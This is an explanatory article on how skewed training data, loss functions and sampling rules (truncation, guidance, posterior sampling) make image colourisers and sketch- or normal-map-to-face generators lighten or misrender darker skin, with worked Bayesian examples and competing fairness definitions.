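# Skewed training data and biased outputs in image generation: colourisation, edge maps and normal maps

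## Ambiguous inputs and the models that fill them in

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning model that produces an image from an input such as a black-and-white photograph, a line drawing or a text prompt. People use these models to colour archive photographs, turn sketches into portraits and sharpen blurred faces. Many of these inputs are ambiguous, meaning that several full-colour pictures fit them, and the model has to fill in what is missing from what it learned in training. When the missing part is a person's skin colour, a model trained mostly on photographs of light-skinned people may lighten people with darker skin. Researchers have used theory, controlled experiments and audits of working systems to find out how often this happens, and how much of it comes from the training photographs rather than from the way engineers build and score the models.

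### One face, reduced three ways

Software can reduce a colour portrait of a woman standing outdoors to a grey photo, an edge map or a normal map, and each leaves a different amount of her appearance unspecified.

The grey photo loses the least information. It keeps lightness (how light or dark each pixel is) and drops hue and chroma, the strength of the colour. Her features, the texture of her hair and the pattern of her blouse all survive. Her skin tone is ambiguous, even though dark skin photographs darker than light skin under the same light, because each pixel's value depends on both the skin and the lighting. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, Bolkart and colleagues, 2022) treats the picture of a matt surface as albedo, the colour of the surface itself, multiplied by shading, the effect of the light that falls on it. Skin that reflects 60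 per cent of the light gives a pixel value of 0.3 under half-strength light, and so does skin that reflects 30 per cent under full light. No measurement on the face alone can separate the two. The surroundings can help because they carry clues about how bright the scene was, so Feng and colleagues built a system that estimates the light from the whole scene, but a tightly cropped portrait lacks those clues.

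Exposure also changes how light a face looks in a photograph. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared pictures of the same eight people from three cameras. Average face lightness differed by about 22 units between two of the cameras, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 100. Their volunteers' skin, measured with a calibrated sensor, ranged only from about 30 to 70. The gap between the cameras is more than half that range, though it may not be typical, because they chose the images to cover a range of exposures.

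An edge map keeps only the lines where brightness changes sharply, so a smooth dark cheek and a smooth pale cheek both come out blank. An edge map of a woman's portrait still shows the outline of her face, her eyes and lips, the strands or curls of her hair, her collar and perhaps a headscarf. None of these features shows her skin colour, but a model may have learned that certain hair and clothes usually appear with certain skin colours.

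A normal map uses three numbers per pixel to record which way each point of a surface faces. In the formula that Feng and colleagues use, the normal helps to fix the shading, while albedo, the surface's own colour, is a separate factor. Even a perfect normal map therefore doesn't determine the woman's skin colour or the light on her. It still records the shape of her nose and lips, which may hint at a group, but not hair colour, make-up or fabric.

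Outside a laboratory with a 3D scanner, a normal map of a face has to come from another model, which estimates it from a photograph. In *Face Normal Estimation from Rags to Riches*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this task highly ill-posed, because infinitely many surfaces could have produced the same photograph, and they note that accurate real-world training examples are scarce. *FlashNormal* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in normal estimation generally. A single photo does not settle what is shape and what is reflectance, so the method adds a second photo with flash to help tell them apart. With one photo, a darker patch of skin could appear in the map as a dent. Skin pigment may therefore affect a map that should record only shape, and the faces used to train the estimator have already influenced the map before any image generator receives it.

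### Training on degraded photographs

Developers of these models seldom need human labels. They degrade an ordinary photograph by computer, then use the degraded version as the input and the original as the right answer. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a colouriser this way on 1.3 million photographs. The network had to predict each photograph's two colour channels from its lightness channel. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, did the same with outlines. An automatic edge detector traced 137,000 pictures of handbags, and a network learned to reconstruct the pictures from the tracings. Similar models could also handle human sketches, although the only outlines in their training data were automatic tracings. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes an early system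 that first generated a normal map and then turned it into a picture of a scene.

During training, the network receives a degraded picture and produces a full one. A scoring rule called a loss function compares the result with the original and returns a penalty. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. After repeating these steps enough times, engineers freeze the numbers and feed in pictures that have no colour original.

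Suppose two training photographs have almost the same grey version, but one shows a dark-skinned man in bright sun and the other a light-skinned man in shade. The network receives nearly identical inputs, and the training loop penalises it against two different answers. If nothing else in the pictures separates the two men, the network can lower its average penalty only by adjusting to how often each answer appears. That frequency depends on the training mix, the shares of demographic groups among the training images. The network has no other source for the missing information unless a user adds it by hand or in a text prompt. Where the input does determine the answer, the network can learn to follow the input, and the training mix should count for much less.

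### From many possible answers to one picture

Two models trained on the same photographs can still render an ambiguous face differently, because the scoring rule and the network's design affect how each model turns a range of possible answers into a single picture.

The simplest rule penalises the distance between each output pixel and the original pixel. The best output for an uncertain pixel is then the mean of the plausible colours if the distance is squared, or their median if it is absolute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an apple, which is typically red, green or yellow. The average is a dull colour that few apples have. Isola and colleagues found the same shift towards grey in street scenes, where a network trained with absolute distance alone coloured a bus grey. A model can therefore wash out people's skin even when its training data is perfectly balanced.

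Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having the network assign a probability to each of 313 colours at every pixel. The system must still return one colour per pixel, so the user doesn't see the other possibilities. Taking the most probable colour gave vivid results with stray blotches, and taking the mean brought back the sepia tint, so they settled on a compromise between the two.

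Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, replace the fixed rule with a second network. The generator makes pictures, the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. Grey buses are easy to identify as fakes, so the generator learns to produce a definite colour. In pix2pix, the software that Isola and colleagues released, both networks also receive the input, so the discriminator can reject a realistic handbag that does not match its outline. Isola and colleagues fed random noise into early versions so that one input could yield several outputs, but the generator learned to ignore it. Even in their final version, the outputs varied only slightly. In practice, a pix2pix-style network therefore gives one output per face, and users cannot generate an alternative.

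Some GANs take no input picture. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which turns a list of random numbers into a face. Such generators are convenient for studying the training mix, because there is no input person whose features could influence the output. One complication is the truncation trick, in which the user avoids the extreme regions of the space that the generator draws from. Karras and colleagues used it for the sample faces they displayed but not when they computed quality scores. Anyone who counts groups among generated faces needs to know which setting produced them, because faces that were rare in training may lie in the regions that truncation cuts away.

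Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a colour photograph, and the network learns to estimate that noise with the clean grey version as a guide. To colour a new photo, the system starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the grey photo at each step. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so a researcher can colour the same face a hundred times and count the results. In *Palette*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2021) state the aim as learning p(*y* | *x*), the probability of each colour image *y* given the grey image *x*. When they scored the noise estimate by absolute instead of squared error, the outputs became markedly less diverse, even though the training photographs were the same. Systems such as ControlNet extend this approach by adding an edge map or normal map as a guide to a diffusion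 model that already generates images from text.

The results can be very convincing. Saharia and colleagues showed people a real colour photo beside Palette's recolouring and asked which came from a camera. People chose the recolouring 47.8 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But plausible colours may still be wrong, and a viewer who cannot spot the recolouring is unlikely to notice that a stranger's skin colour has changed.

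### Measuring skin colour and race

To show that a model changed somebody's skin or group, researchers need a measure of both, and every measure in use has known faults.

The direct way to measure skin colour is to compute it from the pixels. Most studies use the CIELAB colour space, which describes a colour by three numbers: L\* for lightness, a\* for green to red, and b\* for blue to yellow. The hue angle is arctan(b\*/a\*), and for skin it lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) argue in *Beyond Skin Tone* for reporting lightness and hue angle together, since two people can match in one and differ in the other. They class skin as light above an L\* of 60 and as yellow above a hue angle of 55°.

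An older measure, the Individual Typology Angle or ITA, squeezes lightness and yellowness into one number:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Skin with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 15 scores 45°, which counts as light. Skin with the same b\* and an L\* of 40 scores about −34°, which counts as dark. The formula leaves out a\*, the red component. Cook and colleagues object that its reference lightness of 50 has no theoretical support.

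All these numbers measure apparent colour, the colour in the picture, so they don't separate the effects of pigment, light and exposure. This is less of a problem for colourisation, because comparing the output with the original, which has the same light and camera, cancels most of these effects. With an edge map or a normal map, the model generates the lighting as well as the skin, so a darker face in the output may just be in the shade.

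Skin-tone scales rely on human judgement. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was created to classify how white skin burns and tans in ultraviolet light; dermatologists later added types for brown and black skin. The Monk scale is a palette of ten colours from which a rater picks the closest match. Cook and colleagues asked more than 1,700 volunteers to rate their own skin and compared the ratings with sensor readings. Measured skin colour, race and test conditions together accounted for about 57 per cent of the variation in Monk ratings, while the best model for Fitzpatrick ratings accounted for only 30 per cent.

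Their second experiment had a more awkward result for anyone who audits images. Human raters corrected for some of the lighting that misleads a pixel count, but perceived race affected how they judged skin tone. About 1,500 people rated the eight photographed faces, four of Black subjects and four of White ones. They compensated well for differences between cameras. The 22-unit difference in image lightness moved Monk ratings by the equivalent of only 2.4 units. However, raters of every race judged Black subjects to be darker than White subjects whose skin measured the same, by the equivalent of 17.6 units. Eight faces is a small set, but an effect of that size is hard to dismiss.

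Other studies record perceived race instead of skin colour, meaning the category that viewers or a classifier assign to a face, not the person's identity. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) defend this choice by arguing that skin colour is one-dimensional and race is not. In their data, the ITA values of East Asian and White faces overlap so much that skin colour cannot separate the two groups. They used seven categories, showed each face to three online workers, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, three new workers labelled the face, and the researchers dropped it if those workers also disagreed. They then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand every face where its label differed from the workers'. This procedure makes the labels consistent but cannot ensure that they are true, and it discards the faces that viewers find hardest to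 categorise.

Auditors with thousands of generated faces to label usually use a classifier. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out that even a good classifier can give misleading totals, because the error depends on its accuracy for each group and not just on the average. If 10 per cent of the outputs belong to group B and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups, it finds 9.5 of the 10 real cases in every hundred and wrongly adds 4.5 from the other 90, so it reports 14 per cent. If the true split is even and the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time for group A and 85 per cent for group B, it reports 43.5 per cent for B, which makes a balanced generator look skewed. Small differences between two models are therefore weak evidence unless somebody has checked a sample by hand.

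### The face collections

Three collections of face photographs, all made for other purposes, recur in this research. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, which was assembled to train software that predicts facial attributes. It holds about 200,000 pictures of 10,000 celebrities, with labels for forty traits such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "pale skin", but none for race. Karras and colleagues made FFHQ, a set of 70,000 sharp portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as a test bed for GANs. On the dataset's page, *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, NVIDIA warns that the pictures came with "all the biases of that website" and that nobody should use them to develop facial recognition. Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace, the only one of the three designed to balance racial groups, to train and test classifiers of race, gender and age. It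 has 108,501 images, and researchers now often use it to label the output of generators trained on the other two.

### Three different complaints

When people call an image model biased, they may mean that it depicts a person as a member of the wrong group, that it produces worse pictures for one group, or that one group rarely appears in its output. These problems have different remedies, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

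A 1943 colour photograph shows a woman with a hand drill at an aircraft factory in Tennessee. For the Hyperallergic article *The Limits of Colorization of Historical Images by AI*, an AI researcher converted it to grey and recoloured it with DeOldify, a GAN-based colouriser. Her skin came out lighter than in the original, and the whole picture was duller. *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016) says that colourisers should ideally leave the input's lightness unchanged. If DeOldify does so, the change must be mainly in hue and chroma. The Hyperallergic article attributes it mainly to the scoring rule, which rewards a safe beige when the correct colour is uncertain, but adds that the training photographs probably contain more white people too. One picture cannot settle which explanation is right, but it does show that lightened skin alone does not prove that the training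 data were skewed.

The clearest figures on worse quality come from a related task, recovering a face's albedo from a photo. Feng and colleagues tested six published methods on computer-rendered faces whose true albedo they knew. One typical method missed the skin tone by about 8° of ITA for medium-light skin and by 70° for the darkest. Another, trained on faces shot in dim light, showed the opposite pattern, with errors of 95° for the lightest skin and 12° for the darkest. The researchers then ran their own network with different statistical models of faces. With a widely used model built from two hundred white subjects, the error on the darkest skin was 46°. With a model they built from 54 scans across the full range of skin types, it fell to 18°, and the error on the lightest skin did not rise. Because little besides the face data changed, this comparison is better evidence for the role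 of the training mix than the 1943 photograph.

Thong and colleagues generated 10,000 faces with each of two models trained on FFHQ, a GAN and a diffusion model, and found that dark skin with a yellow hue was scarce in both sets, as it is in FFHQ itself. Because these generators start from random numbers, they did not lighten any particular person's skin, and the bias lies in how rarely the group appears across the whole set of images.

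Totals can also hide errors. Suppose a colouriser receives fifty photos from each of two groups and gives ten people in each group the other group's skin colour. Twenty people now have the wrong skin colour, but an auditor who only counts groups finds nothing wrong because the output still splits fifty-fifty.

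## What a skewed dataset predicts in theory

Probability theory gives an exact answer for an idealised model that has learned its training photographs perfectly and uses everything the input reveals. The answer comes from Bayes' rule, which combines two quantities. The prior is how common each kind of image is before anyone looks at the input, and the model learns it from the training mix. The likelihood is how often each kind of image would produce this particular input. Together they give the posterior, which is how probable each possible image is given the input. For a colour image *x* and an ambiguous input *y*, the rule is

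p(*x* | *y*) = p(*y* | *x*) × p(*x*) / p(*y*)

Here p(*x*) is the prior, p(*y* | *x*) the likelihood and p(*x* | *y*) the posterior. Dividing by p(*y*), the overall frequency of the input, makes the probabilities add up to one.

### An invented example with 1,000 people

Suppose a training set contains portraits of 900 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Software converts each portrait to greyscale, which leaves the face looking either "dim" or "bright". Because lighting and exposure vary, 75 per cent of the darker-skinned people and 25 per cent of the lighter-skinned people look dim. Real skin colour does not fall into two classes, but the same arithmetic applies to finer classes.

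Of the 300 dim faces, 75 belong to darker-skinned people and 225 to lighter-skinned people, so a dim face has a 25 per cent chance of belonging to a darker-skinned person. Only 25 of the 700 bright faces belong to darker-skinned people, so the chance for a bright face is about 3.6 per cent. If the input carries no information about skin, as with an edge map in which hair and clothes give no clues, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

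A dim face is three times as common among darker-skinned people, but it more probably belongs to someone with lighter skin, because lighter-skinned people are far more common in the training set. This inference is correct if the people who use the system resemble the training set, since three out of four dim faces then belong to lighter-skinned people. A picture cannot show a 25 per cent chance that the person has darker skin, so the system needs a rule for turning the posterior into one face.

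### Three output rules

*A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) describes three rules for choosing one image: take the one with the highest posterior probability, take the one with the smallest expected squared error, or draw one at random from the posterior.

A model that always picks the most probable output gives every face lighter skin, because lighter skin has a probability of 75 per cent for dim faces and about 96 per cent for bright ones. All 100 darker-skinned people are therefore shown with lighter skin. This amplifies the skew in the training data, raising the lighter-skinned share from 90 per cent to 100 per cent.

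Posterior sampling gives darker skin to 25 per cent of the dim faces and 3.6 per cent of the bright ones. That makes 75 dim and 25 bright faces with darker skin, or 100 in 1,000, the same share as in the training mix. But only about 20 of the 100 people who really have darker skin keep it in the output. The other 80 or so get lighter skin, and about 80 lighter-skinned people get darker skin. Whether this is fair depends on the definition of fairness.

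Suppose each group has one typical skin colour, coded as 60 for lighter skin and 30 for darker skin. A network that minimises squared error does best by giving a dim face the weighted average, 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5, a colour that nobody in the training set has. That is 7.5 points from the right colour for a lighter-skinned person and 22.5 points for a darker-skinned person. A network trained to minimise absolute error would return the median, 60, and so give everyone in this example lighter skin, just as choosing the most probable output does.

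Posterior sampling does poorly on common metrics. Choosing the most probable output gives the right skin colour for 900 of the 1,000 people, while sampling does so for only about 840. On dim faces, the average squared error is 168.75 for the averaged colour, 225 for lighter skin every time, and 337.5 for sampling. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) notes that posterior sampling always has exactly twice the smallest achievable squared error, which here is the error of the averaged colour. A developer who chose between the three rules by accuracy or squared error would therefore reject sampling, the only one that preserves the training mix.

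In return, sampled pictures look more natural. *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021) found them sharper and closer to the statistics of real photographs than the other two kinds of answer. Because the outputs are random, a user who dislikes one can also run the system again until it represents them, as Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues point out in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021). This works tolerably for a darker-skinned person with a dim face, who has a 76 per cent chance of seeing darker skin at least once in five tries. With a bright face, the chance is only about 30 per cent in ten tries. *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* (2023) objects more generally that a reasonably small number of samples cannot show a user the range of possibilities, and proposes choosing a small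 set of deliberately different pictures instead.

Sampling reproduces the users' own mix only if they resemble the training set. Suppose the same model serves 1,000 people, half of whom have darker skin. It still uses the 90/10 prior, so only about 143 outputs have darker skin, and roughly 400 of the 500 darker-skinned users receive lighter skin. Lighter skin makes up 86 per cent of the outputs, slightly below its 90 per cent share of the training set, so this is not amplification as defined here. The result is still bad for the users, and it is caused by the data.

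### How much evidence a minority needs

It is easier to see when the most-probable output changes if the probabilities are written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the input is in one group than in the other. In the example, darker skin starts at odds of 1 to 9, and a dim face has a likelihood ratio of 3 in its favour, which raises the odds to 1 to 3. The most probable output switches to darker skin only when the ratio exceeds 9. That threshold would be 4 if the majority's share were 80 per cent and 19 if it were 95 per cent.

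Jalal and colleagues used this reasoning to intervene in an argument about blame. An upsampling program had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white man, and some commentators put this down to unrepresentative training data. Jalal and colleagues agreed that the data were skewed but argued that the algorithm made matters worse. They imagined a collection with 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats, and photographs so noisy that even the most cat-like one favours "cat" by at most two to one. The probability of a dog is then never lower than

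0.8 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

An algorithm that maximises accuracy will therefore return a dog for every photograph, including those of cats. In the paper's cats-and-dogs experiment, the upsampler's errors also fell mainly on the minority class.

I find the argument convincing within its limits. It implies that the training data determine the prior, and the output rule determines whether the outputs reproduce or amplify it. The table repeats the skin-colour example with other training mixes, assuming the mix of users matches the training mix.

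| Darker-skinned share of training mix | Chance of darker skin given "dim" | Darker skin in outputs, most-probable | Darker skin in outputs, sampling | Darker-skinned people rendered correctly, most-probable | Darker-skinned people rendered correctly, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 30% | 56% | 40% | 30% | 75% | 45% |
| 20% | 43% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 34% |
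| 10% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

Always choosing the most probable output can favour the minority. When darker-skinned people make up 30 per cent of the dataset, this rule produces darker skin too often and works better for them than sampling does. Below 25 per cent, it never produces darker skin. Whether the rule amplifies the majority therefore depends on how strong the evidence is relative to the imbalance, and near the threshold a small change in the dataset can greatly change the outputs.

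The most probable single image need not come from the most common group, which the two-colour example doesn't show. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) includes a test with 54,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 5,400 blank ones. Digits outnumber blanks ten to one, but the blank picture is thousands of times as common as any particular picture of a digit. If the noise is heavy enough, the most probable image is therefore the blank. By the same logic, the most probable image could come from a minority whose photographs are all much alike rather than from a more varied majority.

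Bayes' rule works the same way whichever group is the majority, so researchers can test the theory by swapping the majority and the minority in the training set. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between replicating an imbalance in the training data, exacerbating it whichever group is larger, and treating particular groups differently. The swap should reverse the first two kinds of bias. A bias that keeps its direction needs another explanation, such as poorer photographs of one group.

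### Hair, clothes and settings

Real inputs contain more evidence than the brightness of a face. For example, Zhang and colleagues' colouriser can recognise grass from its texture, and grass is typically green. They admit that this approach fails for croquet balls, which could be almost any colour. Skin is an intermediate case, because hair, clothes and settings give only partial clues to its colour.

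Suppose that, in the 90/10 example, 60 per cent of the darker-skinned people have a certain hairstyle, against 5 per cent of the lighter-skinned people. The hairstyle is then twelve times as common among darker-skinned people. An edge map that shows it raises the chance of darker skin from 10 to 57 per cent, enough to change even the most probable output. For darker-skinned people with any other hairstyle, the chance of a darker-skinned output drops to about 4.5 per cent. Lighter-skinned people with the first hairstyle will often come out darker. The cue makes skin colour more accurate for people who look typical of their group in the training set and less accurate for those who don't.

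A model can also produce biased outputs from a dataset with equal numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people if other cues in the images correlate with skin tone. For example, 40 per cent of the lighter-skinned people might be sitting in offices, but only 10 per cent of the darker-skinned people. If an input shows an office and gives no other hint of skin tone, the chance that the person has darker skin is 20 per cent. A model trained on this dataset would lighten most darker-skinned office workers.

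Several cues at once are harder to analyse. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the cues are independent within each group, but hair, clothes and make-up often go together. Image generators also appear to link traits. When Karras and colleagues reversed the internal numbers that StyleGAN used for a face, they noticed that age, colouring, hair length and gender often flipped together. They observed this in example pictures and did not measure it, but it suggests that pushing a generator towards one trait can change others too.

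### Trading variety for quality

Many systems use something between posterior sampling and the most probable output, because rare outputs tend to look worse. Zhang and colleagues' compromise between the mean and the most probable colour is a simple case. Their system raises each colour's probability to the power 1/*T*, rescales the results to add up to one, and then takes the mean. Setting *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as *T* approaches zero only the most probable colour remains. At their chosen value of *T* = 0.38, the 25 per cent chance of darker skin for a dim face shrinks to about 5 per cent before the averaging.

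They also gave rare colours extra weight during training, to counter the skew towards common ones. This works much like repeating the photographs that contain those colours, so it changes the prior without new data. However, the rare colours in their collection were the strongly saturated ones, so there is no particular reason to expect the correction to rebalance skin tones.

GANs make this trade with the truncation trick. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), stricter truncation improved the individual pictures but reduced their variety. Karras and colleagues' version finds the average position **w̄** of all faces in the generator's internal space and pulls each face **w** towards it:

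**w′** = **w̄** + ψ(**w** − **w̄**)

With ψ = 1 the face stays as it is, and with ψ = 0 the generator produces the same average face every time. Suppose, in another invented example, that a generator produces darker skin only when one internal number, which follows a bell curve, falls in its top 10 per cent. Setting ψ to 0.7 then cuts the share of darker-skinned faces to about 3.4 per cent, and 0.5 cuts it to about half a per cent. The result depends on where the minority lies. If the boundary between two equal groups ran through the average face, truncation would not change their shares. Maluleke and colleagues found that a StyleGAN preserved the racial mix of its training data without truncation, and that truncation exaggerated the imbalance.

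Diffusion models have a counterpart called classifier-free guidance, and its predicted effect is less obvious. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a network to estimate the noise in a picture both with the input and without it. At each step the system exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × estimate with input − *w* × estimate without input

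In theory, guidance targets a distribution proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power 1 + *w*. It should therefore strengthen the evidence and leave the prior unchanged. With *w* = 1, the evidence for darker skin from a dim face increases from 3:1 to 9:1, and the chance of darker skin rises from 25 to 50 per cent. For a bright face, that chance falls from 3.6 to about 1.2 per cent. For an input with no information about skin, it stays at the prior of 10 per cent.

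The calculation assumes that the estimate made without the input accurately reflects the training mix. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, doubt this because diffusion models produce much worse pictures without an input than with one. They treat the input-free estimate as a coarse approximation that merges the separate possibilities into a single cluster. If it is too coarse to distinguish the two skin colours, the same formula with *w* = 1 squares the posterior odds, so that 1 to 3 becomes 1 to 9. The chance of darker skin for a dim face then falls from 25 to 10 per cent, whereas the textbook version predicted a rise to 50. This is still only a rough guide, because guided sampling does not draw exactly from the distribution in the formula.

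Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analysed denoising using a simplified model in which each possible answer is a bell-shaped cluster. Early on, when the picture is almost all noise, guidance pulls it towards the weighted average of the possible answers, which lies closer to the more common one. Later, the answers separate and guidance no longer favours either, but few pictures are still close enough to the rarer answer to reach it. In the last stage, guidance makes pictures of the same kind more alike. Consistent with this account, their experiments with large diffusion models found that strong early guidance reduced overall variety and strong late guidance removed variation in fine detail.

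Guidance can also create an imbalance where none existed. Pfrommer and colleagues chose text prompts whose unguided outputs split almost evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right, or two colours of flower. As they increased the guidance, one option became more common. As their theory predicted, it was the option that appeared when they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise. The other option became rarer but did not vanish, and their theory also limits how far the outputs can shift towards one option. These tests did not involve skin colour, but they give a reason to doubt that balanced training data guarantee balanced outputs.

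The same trained model can therefore look biased or not, depending on the settings used to generate images. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a diffusion model on an altered version of FFHQ in which nearly all the young faces were female and nearly all the old faces male. Stronger guidance made the link between age and gender tighter than in the training set, whereas weak guidance with few denoising steps made it looser. They also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for portraits of a lawyer. When they changed only the number of steps, the share of portraits showing the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent. They attribute the lower bias at low step counts to numerical errors, which scatter the pictures away from the distribution that the model learned. If so, taking fewer steps reduces bias only by making the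 output a less accurate reflection of what the model learned.

### Where real networks depart from the theory

Real networks learn their training photographs imperfectly, and they learn rare kinds of image worst. Karras and colleagues observe that parts of the training data with few examples are likely to be hard for any generator to learn. GANs can fail to produce some kinds of image at all, a fault known as mode dropping. The network's prior may therefore be more skewed than the training mix, even before anyone applies an output rule.

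Having few examples makes this worse. The invented training set has 100 darker-skinned people, of whom 25 have bright faces. If one in ten of those 25 wears a headscarf, the network has two or three examples of such a person to learn from. It has to rely on similar photographs, most of which show lighter skin. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this, because it takes the probabilities as given. *CADS* (2023) reports a related problem in diffusion models trained on small datasets, including one trained on about 10,000 fashion photographs to generate people. Their outputs for a given input varied little even with weak guidance. Jalal and colleagues add that a model could get the proportions right and still produce poor pictures of a minority if the training set had too few photographs of that group, or bad ones.

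A method described as sampling may not actually sample. Diffusion Posterior Sampling is a popular way to restore images using a diffusion model not trained for the task. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it to enlarge small pictures eightfold and compared the results with those of a diffusion model trained for that task, using 50 outputs from each method. The outputs of Diffusion Posterior Sampling were sharp but varied far less. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method behaves more like choosing the most probable output than like sampling. If they are right, a developer who uses it to reproduce the mix in the training data could amplify the skew instead.

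Finally, applying the theory requires knowing the training mix, which outsiders rarely do for large commercial or web-trained models. Roos and colleagues did not calculate a baseline for Stable Diffusion, which learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, because its long training captions differ from the short prompts that auditors use. They cite earlier work by Seshadri and colleagues, in which allowing for this difference removed much, but not all, of the model's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes. Comparing outputs with census figures can show that a model's pictures are more stereotyped than the world, but the training photographs may have been just as stereotyped. Even developers who control the data can't easily tell which mix will produce the outputs they want. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, lists this as an open problem because setting a group's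 share of the training data equal to the share wanted in the outputs is not enough, and no current training method reliably produces the desired result.

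## What a fair reconstruction would be

Fairness definitions written for lending or hiring software don't transfer well to image reconstruction. A loan is a good outcome for every applicant, but the good outcome in reconstruction depends on the person's group, because the picture should show a member of that group. Jalal and colleagues therefore wrote new definitions. When an input has lost enough information, some people will be reconstructed as members of another group whatever the developer does, and the definitions specify when those errors count as equitable.

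### Four definitions

In the formulas, *x* is the original picture, *y* the ambiguous input, *x̂* the output, and A and B any two groups.

Representation demographic parity, or parity for short, means that members of every group are equally likely to come out as members of their own group:

Pr(*x̂* ∈ A | *x* ∈ A) = Pr(*x̂* ∈ B | *x* ∈ B)

Proportional representation means that each group has the same share of the outputs as of the people put in:

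Pr(*x̂* ∈ A) = Pr(*x* ∈ A)

Conditional proportional representation is stricter, because the shares must match for every single input:

Pr(*x̂* ∈ A | *y*) = Pr(*x* ∈ A | *y*)

If a quarter of the people who could be the subject of a grey photo have darker skin, a fair model must show darker skin in a quarter of its colourings of that photo.

Symmetric pairwise error means that as many members of A come out as B as members of B come out as A:

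Pr(*x̂* ∈ B, *x* ∈ A) = Pr(*x̂* ∈ A, *x* ∈ B)

A system that meets the conditional criterion also makes symmetric errors, and a system that makes symmetric errors also keeps the groups' shares. Neither implication holds in reverse. If ten people from A come out as B, ten from B as C and ten from C as A, the shares stay the same, but the errors are not symmetric because nobody from B comes out as A. In the 90/10 example, a system that gave darker skin to a random tenth of all faces would make symmetric errors but fail the conditional criterion, because it would ignore whether a face is dim or bright.

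The table applies the definitions to that example, with 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned users. "Balanced" means the model learned from equal numbers of both groups.

| Training mix and output rule | Darker-skinned people who keep their skin colour | Lighter-skinned people who keep theirs | Darker to lighter | Lighter to darker | Darker skin in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10, most-probable | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
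| 90/10, sampling | 20% | 91% | 80 | 80 | 10% |
| Balanced, sampling | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5 | 337.5 | 40% |
| Balanced, most-probable | 75% | 75% | 25 | 225 | 30% |

Posterior sampling with the 90/10 mix meets every criterion except parity. Its errors are symmetric because, at a given brightness, the skin tones in the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution. For a dim face, the chance that the person has darker skin and the picture shows lighter skin is 0.25 × 0.75, and the opposite error is equally likely. Among 300 dim faces that makes about 56 errors each way, and the 700 bright faces add about 24 each way.

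Balanced training produces parity between two groups if the developer samples outputs. Errors in a balanced population are then equally numerous in both directions, so groups of equal size have equal error rates. Balanced training also produces parity if the developer uses the most probable output, provided the invented clues are equally reliable for both groups. Jalal and colleagues proved that some weighting of the training groups also gives parity when there are more than two groups, although the right weights may be unequal.

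### Why parity and matching shares conflict

Parity and proportional representation cannot both hold if one group makes up more than half of the population and its members sometimes can't be told apart from other people in the input. Jalal and colleagues prove this by counting the people who change groups. Let *m* be the majority's share of the population and α the chance that a person's group is preserved in the output, which parity makes equal for everyone. A fraction (1 − α)*m* of the population then leaves the majority. At most (1 − α)(1 − *m*) can join it, even if every misrendered minority member comes out as part of the majority. Since *m* is larger than 1 − *m*, more people leave than join, so the majority's share of the outputs is smaller than its share of the population.

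In the example with balanced training and sampling, 337.5 lighter-skinned people come out darker and 37.5 darker-skinned people come out lighter, so the number of darker faces rises from 100 to 400. The conflict disappears if the input always identifies the group, or if there are two groups of the same size.

Which criterion matters more depends on who will look at the pictures. A family that colours one portrait of a grandmother cares about the chance that it shows her real skin colour, and if that chance is low, correct totals across many portraits don't help. A museum that publishes all 1,000 portraits has a different problem, because visitors would see four times as many darker-skinned people as the town had.

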